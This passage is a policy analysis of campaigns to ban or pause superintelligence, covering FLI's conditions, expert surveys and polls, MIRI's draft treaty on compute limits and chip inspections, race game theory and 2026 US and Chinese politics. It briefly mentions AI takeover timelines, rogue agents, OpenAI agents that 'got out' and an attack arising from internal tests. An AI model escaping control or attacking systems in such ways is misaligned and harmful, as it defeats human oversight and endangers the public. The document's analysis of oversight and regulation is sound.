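Even if society is unprepared, the choice between stopping and slowing down depends on how long the preparations take. Companies and governments could agree within weeks on whom to contact about a rogue agent, and Amodei's outline would leave ample time for that. The EU took 63 months to go from proposing an AI law to enforcing it on general-purpose models. A delay of a few months would hardly help a legislature that works at this speed, and it would help even less with alignment if nobody knows how long the research will take. Campaigners can therefore reasonably say that pacing on Amodei's terms would not leave enough time to develop laws and control methods, even if they drop the claim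 that superintelligence is uncontrollable.

Unpreparedness also leaves open who should stop first. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling individual companies, employees and countries to stop alone, which he thinks would make a good outcome less likely if there were no global pause. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too.

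### Broad scientific consensus

FLI's first condition is a broad scientific consensus that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably". The meaning of that condition could vary widely with who counts as a scientist.

The largest survey of AI researchers suggests that they disagree about how fast AI should progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked in late 2023 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower than at present, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Their answers also depended on how questions were worded. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. When the question specified that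 the cause was a human failure to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%, although this is only one way such an outcome could happen and so should be less likely.

That survey predates nearly everything that now worries people about self-improving AI. More recent evidence comes from experts who chose to speak up, so it does not show what the typical researcher thinks. In the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, went further in November. According to Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano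 thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

On this evidence, FLI's first condition is clearly unmet, whether the judges are academics, company researchers or both. The choice of judges would matter if opinions began to shift. Company researchers know the most about the newest models but often own shares whose value depends on them. Academics are more independent but may never have seen those models. For climate change, governments nominate the scientists who assess the research and then approve the summary line by line. The panel behind the International AI Safety Report would be a natural starting point for a similar process for AI.

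Under FLI's wording, scientists would have to agree on how developers will behave as well as whether a safe method exists, and computer scientists have no special knowledge of how a company acts when its rival is a month ahead. Even if they agreed on all the facts, they could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment can settle. One scientist might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for cures for most diseases, while another might insist on the safety standards of civil aviation.

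A harder problem is whether anyone can show that superintelligence is safe without building it. People can sometimes do this for a new technology. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists used a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions to calculate that the explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how a trained network will behave.

Without a theory, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope the results carry over. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that they may not. If everyone had paused to study safety before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, researchers would have had to discard most of what they learned. This is an argument for letting AI become more capable in small steps, with time to study each one.

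FLI's prohibition leaves room for that, because it forbids only superintelligence. PauseAI's treaty does not, which makes it harder to meet PauseAI's demand that developers first learn how to make AI safe. But even FLI's prohibition might make the most informative experiments illegal, because AI that beats top experts at virtually every task already comes close to FLI's definition of superintelligence. *AI 2040* also forecasts, by default, only two months between the arrival of such AI and superintelligence, which would leave researchers little time. FLI could make an exception for licensed research in sealed laboratories, but those laboratories would then be building the AI that FLI wants to prohibit, although under better supervision.

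How hard the first condition is to meet depends on what evidence scientists will accept. It may be very demanding, but developers could meet it one day if evidence from slightly weaker systems is enough. If scientists insist on evidence about superintelligence itself, the condition may be nearly impossible to meet, which would effectively make FLI's conditional prohibition a permanent ban.

### Strong public buy-in

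FLI published a poll of 2,000 American adults in October 2025, shortly before its Statement on Superintelligence. In the poll, 64% thought developers should not create superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or should never create it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The following table compares this poll with FLI's March 2026 poll and three polls by other organisations.

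| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | American adults | Support for a pause on some kinds of AI development, in several wordings | 58–61% for, 19–23% against |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 American adults | Support for a similar pause, in more neutral wording | 51% for, 25% against |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
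| FLI, October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when developers should create superhuman AI | 64% for "never" or "not until proven safe" |
| FLI, March 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until someone proves it safe | 69% for |

Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to the effective altruism movement, tested the same idea as YouGov that spring and found 7 to 10 points less support. It suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the gap. A bare majority still supported a pause. The Gallup result is much higher, probably because rules sound less drastic than a pause and because Gallup mentioned data security, which many people want whatever they think of superintelligence.

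FLI's phrase "until proven safe" also makes it easy to agree, because few people would say that a company should sell a medicine or a car before anyone has shown that it is safe. None of the questions in the table mentions the usual objections to a ban, such as delayed cures for diseases or China taking the lead. A poll that mentioned them would probably find less support, though it is hard to guess how much less.

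FLI's two polls differ by five points, but their questions differed and one sampled likely voters, who tend to be older than other adults, so the difference does not show that opposition grew over the winter. More recently, Rodriguez reported that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. That view is as consistent with Amodei's outline as with Casar's ban, since Amodei also thinks AI is moving too fast.

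The 64% in FLI's October poll combines people who answered "never", and so support a permanent ban, with people who answered "not until proven safe", which is FLI's own position. The second group has said, in effect, that they would drop their opposition if superintelligence were proven safe. Their consent therefore depends on scientists proving it safe, which makes FLI's two conditions less independent than they look. Sanders and Casar can't cite the whole 64% as support for a ban that would continue after such proof.

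These polls show only that Americans are currently unwilling to let companies build superintelligence without restrictions. FLI has not said how it would recognise strong buy-in if opinion changed, or whether Americans could give it on behalf of everyone else. A vote would be more binding than a poll, but it can also be distorted. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on its first nuclear power station, which was already complete. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some Austrians probably voted against him rather than the reactor. The opponents won with 50.5% of the vote, and the plant never opened.

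## Whether a ban could be enforced across borders

A ban on superintelligence would have to cover computers everywhere, including in countries whose governments had not agreed to it, because campaigners fear such a system wherever it is built. Austrians, by contrast, could close their reactor by a vote because it stood in Austria. The most detailed design for a superintelligence ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It sets out a treaty of 15 articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and his colleagues call their numbers best guesses and admit that governments do not yet have the will to adopt anything like it.

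### What the draft treaty would require

Under Article I of the draft treaty, each member state would promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone else from doing so on its territory. Nobody knows which step would be the last before superintelligence, so members would also have to prohibit work that materially advances towards it. They would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent such work in countries outside the treaty. The first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is weaker, since nuclear-armed members promise only not to pass on their weapons or help others make them. The draft defines superintelligence by its power to destroy humanity, but officials would rarely have to apply that test, because any unauthorised AI development above the draft's limits would be treated as an attempt to build superintelligence.

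The draft's main limits are on training compute. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the limit in the Sanders–Casar pause and about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running their existing models but could put no more than 10^23 operations into improving one. A technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

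Under the draft, governments would enforce these limits by registering and monitoring AI chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with less computing power could not easily break the ban. Governments would have 120 days to find, register and gather the chips. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

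The deadline looks optimistic even by MIRI's own timetable. Governments would locate groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and groups of more than 100 by day 100, but the smallest registered groups only after two years. New chips would be easier to track, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

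Members would also ban or supervise research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train a model on scattered computers. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing such work, but not research on particular uses such as drug discovery. Scher and his colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They believe governments could enforce this because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials would interview these people, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

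Inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check what registered chips were doing. They could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. If a government suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours.

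However, each challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which would initially consist of only the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Both countries would still have their satellites and spies, and a veto would look suspicious, but neither could be sure of proving that the other had cheated.

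Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. Members could respond to a suspected superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its registered chips and chip-making equipment.

### If one country stops

Opponents of a halt often argue that if the United States stops, China will build superintelligence first. Scher and his colleagues accept this argument when only one country halts. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt without enforcement in other countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

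Whether a joint halt could hold depends on what each government thinks it would gain by breaking it. Suppose countries A and B each choose to stop or to race, and both believe that the winner could safely control superintelligence. For illustration, let winning be worth 10, losing −10 and a joint halt 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which averages 0, but the race lowers each country's result by 2. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

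| Winning is safe | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| A races | 10, −10 | −2, −2 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 0 if B stops, and −2 instead of −10 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get −2, although both would prefer that they both stop. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose both believe that superintelligence would be a disaster worth −100 to everyone, whoever built it.

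| Superintelligence is a disaster | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| A races | −100, −100 | −102, −102 |

Each country is now better off stopping, whether or not the other does. If both governments were certain of this, they would have little need for a treaty to restrain each other, but they would still need one to restrain everyone else.

Governments are unlikely to be certain whether superintelligence would be a disaster. Let p be the chance that it would be, and let the first table apply if it wouldn't. If B has stopped, racing is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p to A, which is negative once p is above about 9%. If B is racing, A does better by racing too unless p is above 80%, because A might win. When p is between about 9% and 80%, each country wants to do what the other does, so its choice depends on how sure it is that the other has stopped.

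| Chance of disaster | Best choice if B has stopped | Best choice if B is racing | How sure A must be that B has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | Race | No certainty is enough |
| 10% | Stop | Race | 88% |
| 20% | Stop | Race | 33% |
| 50% | Stop | Race | 6% |
| 100% | Stop | Stop | A stops anyway |

Verification therefore matters most when governments are moderately worried. At a 10% chance of disaster, which Scher and his colleagues call unacceptable, a country would need to be almost 90% sure that its rival was complying. A very frightened government would stop on much weaker evidence, and one confident that disaster was unlikely would continue even if inspectors assured it that its rival had stopped.

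The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If a disaster is worth −1,000 instead of −100, a country that trusts its rival to stop should stop at a risk of only 1%. For human extinction, −1,000 may be the better figure, since extinction is surely more than ten times as bad as coming second to China. But how bad a disaster would be matters to a government only if it believes the risk is real, and the two governments may disagree about how likely a disaster is. If A puts the chance at 50% and B puts it at 5%, B will race however worried A is.

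Penalties could still deter B. Suppose B sees no danger, but a secret project has a probability d of being caught, and sabotage and sanctions would then leave B with a payoff of −5. If A stops, B's expected payoff from racing is 10(1 − d) − 5d, which is negative once d is above two-thirds. So strong inspections with credible penalties could deter even a country that thinks superintelligence is safe, though someone would first have to persuade it to sign.

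Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign an agreement. They expect political will to follow once leaders understand the risk. That may be too hopeful, because leaders can understand the arguments and still put the risk at 2%, as some researchers do.

### Better algorithms

A limit on training compute weakens as researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. AI that helps with research might speed this up, so the table also includes a factor of six. For each rate, it shows how many operations the methods available when the limit began would need to match a legal run of 10^24 operations. It also shows how long an unregistered group of 16 chips would take to match what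 a 10^24 run achieved at the start.

| Years since the limit began | Worth of a legal run, factor of 3 | Worth of a legal run, factor of 6 | Time for 16 chips, factor of 3 | Time for 16 chips, factor of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 27 days | 3.4 days |

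After three years at the slower rate, a legal training run would be equivalent to a larger run than the one that produced GPT-4. At the faster rate, it would be equivalent to a run nearly half the size of Grok 4's. To cancel the effect, officials would have to cut the limit to 3.7 × 10^22 operations at the slower rate or 4.6 × 10^21 at the faster one. The lower figure is less than half the draft's threshold for reporting a training run.

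The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits at once for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre of FLI similarly proposed an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. But officials can't keep lowering the limit indefinitely, because it would eventually cover ordinary home computers. This approach also works only if algorithms improve gradually. The transformer alone is estimated to have cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress.

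This is why MIRI also wants a ban on the research, the part of the treaty I would least expect to hold.

Officials can count chips more easily than they can detect what a researcher is thinking about or sketching on paper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft, examines how inspectors might check compliance with a research ban but leaves open which research it should cover. Scher and his colleagues cite American export controls on encryption, which lasted until 1996, as a precedent, but a discouraging one, because strong encryption software spread over the internet anyway. However, AI researchers need chips to test most of their ideas, so the limits on training would slow research even where the research ban failed.

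### Spare chips

A halt on training would leave the world's AI chips intact, and a government that abandoned the treaty could start training on them almost immediately. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in under three hours. At the same speed, they would match GPT-4's training compute in a little over two days. The treaty's 12-month notice period would help only if the departing country respected it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT with immediate effect, although that treaty requires three months' notice.

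Scher and his colleagues considered having governments destroy the chips and dismantle the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI and because they think inspections and credible enforcement would be enough. Their draft instead lets the Executive Council cap yearly chip production and bans research into more efficient designs, so the stock of chips would grow slowly. They also mention stronger options they left out, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips.

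These measures deal with a country that breaks out of the halt. A planned end to the halt would be easier to manage, because the council could raise the compute limit in small steps. The danger of a sudden jump is therefore greatest if the treaty collapses.

### Secret projects

Large projects would be hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, along with power lines that satellites can see. Scher and his colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

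A hidden group of 100 chips could pass the 10^24 limit in about four months, but would need more than six years to match GPT-4's training compute. With present methods, projects small enough to escape notice are probably too small to build superintelligence. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same 100 chips could match GPT-4 in under three months. The treaty therefore depends on its research ban to guard against small projects.

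Smuggling makes it uncertain how many AI chips each country would have when a ban began. Scher and his colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a large secret project if someone gathered them in one place. They propose combining sales records, electricity data, interviews and informers, so that anyone breaking the ban would have to evade all of them.

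Inspectors would also need to check how known chips are used, because companies could legally keep running existing models on them. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could limit training by allowing only slow cables. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats finding chips and ruling out large training runs as separate tasks, and assumes "substantial political will" for both.

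But Scher and his colleagues designed the draft for models that, as of August 2025, did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that if models could automate a substantial part of that work, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive. A year later, by Anthropic's own rating, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. Inspectors would now have to distinguish data centres answering customers' questions from those designing better algorithms, and slow cables would not help them do that.

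### Concentrated power and the risk of war

A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would give some people a great deal of power. Governments would know where nearly every large group of AI chips was and would monitor thousands of researchers who had committed no crime. The United States and China could amend the treaty between themselves, and their changes would bind every other member. Scher and his colleagues suggest in a footnote that members might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

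Supporters of a ban reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and they argue that narrow powers, shared control and openness would limit abuse.

The comparison is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its owners could control it. It is weaker for someone who doubts either, because the surveillance would begin immediately to prevent a dictatorship that might never come. It is also somewhat at odds with MIRI's main argument that no company could control a superintelligence. The proposed safeguards depend partly on openness, but American and Chinese intelligence services tend to be secretive.

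The risk of war is at least as serious. The draft would allow a member to attack data centres if it had "credible evidence" that another country was developing superintelligence or intended to do so imminently. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not seize territory. The Executive Council would review the attack, but its decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

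Intelligence about hidden weapons can be badly wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. An AI project would be harder to assess than a chemical weapons plant, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like any other.

Scher and his colleagues argue that spelling out when treaty members may use force makes deterrence clearer and abuse harder. The threat of force might deter a small country with a few thousand chips. It is much less believable against a country with nuclear weapons, and the two countries best able to build superintelligence, the United States and China, both have them. If either cheated, the other would have to choose between letting the work continue and bombing a nuclear power. The treaty therefore depends on both countries continuing to support it.

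### Nuclear and biological weapons treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for an AI treaty. It has 191 members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with some 1,400 cameras. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers well below what people feared in the 1960s. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea left and then tested one. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors discovered how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

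This record is a success by the usual standards of arms control, but a ban on superintelligence with the same record would have failed four times if, as MIRI believes, one superintelligence built anywhere would be fatal. Nuclear states have also avoided using their weapons since 1945 because others could strike back, and that kind of deterrence would do little to restrain an AI system that nobody controlled.

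MIRI's draft would also require the leading countries to give up more than the NPT did, since it would allow nobody to have a superintelligence, though this is fairer than letting five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons earn no money, whereas AI companies and their investors expect enormous profits from more capable models and would lobby against a treaty more forcefully than any warhead manufacturer could.

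AI chips are easier for inspectors to monitor than uranium in one respect, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, while many countries can mine uranium. But a stolen model or a new training method can cross a border in seconds, and the country it came from may never notice.

The treaty banning biological weapons, in force since 1975, shows what can happen when a ban has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from defectors. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss cheating while exposing the secrets of honest laboratories.

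Chips resemble uranium in that inspectors can count them and large installations are hard to hide. AI research is more like biology, where the same laboratory can do permitted or forbidden work and a few skilled people can matter more than the equipment. MIRI's proposed treaty would have to control both chips and research. The Soviet biological weapons case supports the treaty's emphasis on whistleblowers, but it also shows that a determined state can hide a very large programme for years.

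Nuclear arms control also had more time to develop. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of on-and-off talks to agree on the first START treaty, signed in 1991, even though they had been negotiating over nuclear arms since the 1960s and already knew how to count each other's missiles. The two main powers in AI have barely begun to talk about it.

### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

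China's commerce ministry said the US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. China calls it a dialogue on AI and says it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

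The most concrete result is a planned channel for the US and China to warn each other about a serious AI incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also expects the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning. The next round of talks was still due then, and it is unclear whether officials held it before the end of the month.

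In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would likely trigger a notification. A channel between governments would be of little use if companies were slow to report incidents to their own governments. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already identified.

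Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance, a less established outlet, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the two men had also agreed on "minimum guardrails", which it did not specify, and had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

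None of this restricts the development of AI. In MIRI's own six-stage plan for reaching a treaty, joint declarations and secure channels come in the first two stages, and negotiations over limits on training come in the third. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

Rivalry over chips continues alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. These controls may slow Chinese AI, but they give Beijing a reason to build its own supply chain, which would make MIRI's chip register harder to set up.

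Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States led the world in superintelligence and would not allow any global regulation that restrained it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He called the technology almost entirely good, though he said it had some bad elements that needed careful handling. If he believes that, he is playing the first game, in which winning is safe. He and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

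## How lawmakers and governments have responded

Trump opposes both American and global limits on AI, so the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most ambitious response to the campaign so far, has almost no chance of becoming law while he is president. The British government has also declined to back a ban. Individual legislators do support one, mostly progressives in the United States and members of several parties in Britain.

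### What the American ban would do

Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios, and he had already proposed other measures aimed at the AI industry. In March 2026 he proposed a moratorium on new data centres. The bill's outline, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes industry leaders' own warnings, including Musk's remark that AI is like "summoning the demon". In June he introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds into a public fund. Casar, his partner on the ban, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

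Most of their bill concerns AI that falls short of superintelligence. It would set up a licensing system in roughly this order:

1. Companies stop developing advanced AI.
2. The government sets up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts.
3. The department writes safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models, and the pause ends.
4. From then on, a company has to submit its plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it.
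5. The department monitors frontier systems throughout their lives, supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised hacking, and oversees the destruction of any superintelligence.

The monitoring would cover tests inside a company, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the new department began operating. The Department of Homeland Security was operating about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, mainly because it absorbed existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire specialists who can earn far more at AI companies, then write rules that those companies might challenge in court. Two or three years seems a reasonable guess. A president who disliked regulation could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, so AI companies would have a reason to want the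 department running.

Anyone who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the two call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the government dissolves the company. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports only that companies could be "broken up", which is milder because the pieces would stay in business.

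The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. It instructs American diplomats to negotiate and doesn't bind anyone abroad. A hostile RedState article, *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), misreads the provision when it objects that the Senate has no authority over other countries.

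Several employees of AI companies have personally endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times. Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, was more reserved. He said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary", Roll Call reported. His group tries to persuade conservatives, and no ban could pass without support from many of them. If he finds the bill too strong, its sponsors will struggle to find Republican votes.

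### Narrower bills in Congress

Three other proposals have sponsors from both parties, and each asks much less of AI companies.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, then license it | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | In committee, June 2026 |
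| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Set rules for frontier developers, with a standards centre in the Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely | Introduced in September 2026 |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day they introduced it in September 2025 and was still there the following June, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A company that broke the bill's rules would pay at least $1 million a day. According to a machine-written summary by Quiver Quantitative, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes, the energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the testing programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed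 it. Hawley and Blumenthal would therefore collect evidence before Congress decides what to restrict, whereas Sanders and Casar would stop development first because they think the evidence is already bad enough.

At least one other Republican, Sen. Blackburn, supports federal testing. Her office's outline of a much broader proposal, covering children's online safety and other matters, includes an evaluation programme with the same name, also in the Energy Department. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of accidents, including loss of control. If Congress had created it in 2025, officials might have had some of that data before OpenAI's agents got out.

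Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft seems closer to the laws already in force in California and the EU. According to the outline published by Rep. Trahan's office, it would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal testing body, a permanent basis in law. The terms it defines include "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization", which suggests it would call for published safety plans, accident reports and outside checks. It does not define superintelligence, which has the practical advantage that nobody would have to decide whether a model was superintelligent before applying the rules. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's bill is the weakest of the four because, as Common Dreams notes, companies could ignore its guidelines.

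Some governors have acted without waiting for Congress. In September, Maryland's Wes Moore announced a plan to regulate AI, and California's Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both are potential candidates for president in 2028.

### The White House's case against limits

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump repeated his opposition to what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His reason was that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he meant to keep it there.

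Like any case for racing, the argument assumes that the winner could control superintelligence. A large lead also makes caution easier, since the leader can slow down when development becomes dangerous and still stay ahead. MIRI's treaty drafters put the American lead at about six months, which would allow only a short pause. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

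Sanders thinks Trump "has very little understanding of what this issue is about" and mainly fears the economic cost of slowing down. As a precedent for a deal with China, Sanders cites Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite being an "arch-conservative". That treaty shows that rivals can agree on arms control, but Reagan wanted it, and Trump has shown no sign of wanting one on superintelligence.

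Trump has accepted self-regulation. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court could enforce it.

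Outside auditors could be useful if they were free to publish what they found, but the companies' record with voluntary promises gives some reason for doubt. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in its announcement of the ban, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, listed earlier pledges by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models if safeguards fell behind. It accused all three of failing to keep their word. FLI's reviewers had also found in July that these companies had weakened or dropped such pledges. The accord includes no penalty to stop them from doing so again.

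Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, counts Vice President JD Vance among the signs of momentum for one because Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Miotti doesn't say when Vance said this or quote the rest of the remark. As he quotes it, Vance was telling companies to restrain themselves if they thought their product was monstrous, which fits the White House's preference for self-policing at least as well as it fits a ban. The quote doesn't mention legislation, so it doesn't show that Vance disagrees with Trump.

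### Sanders's speech and the midterm elections

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" that required immediate action. He plans to reintroduce his bill in the session that begins in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He must reintroduce it because unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends.

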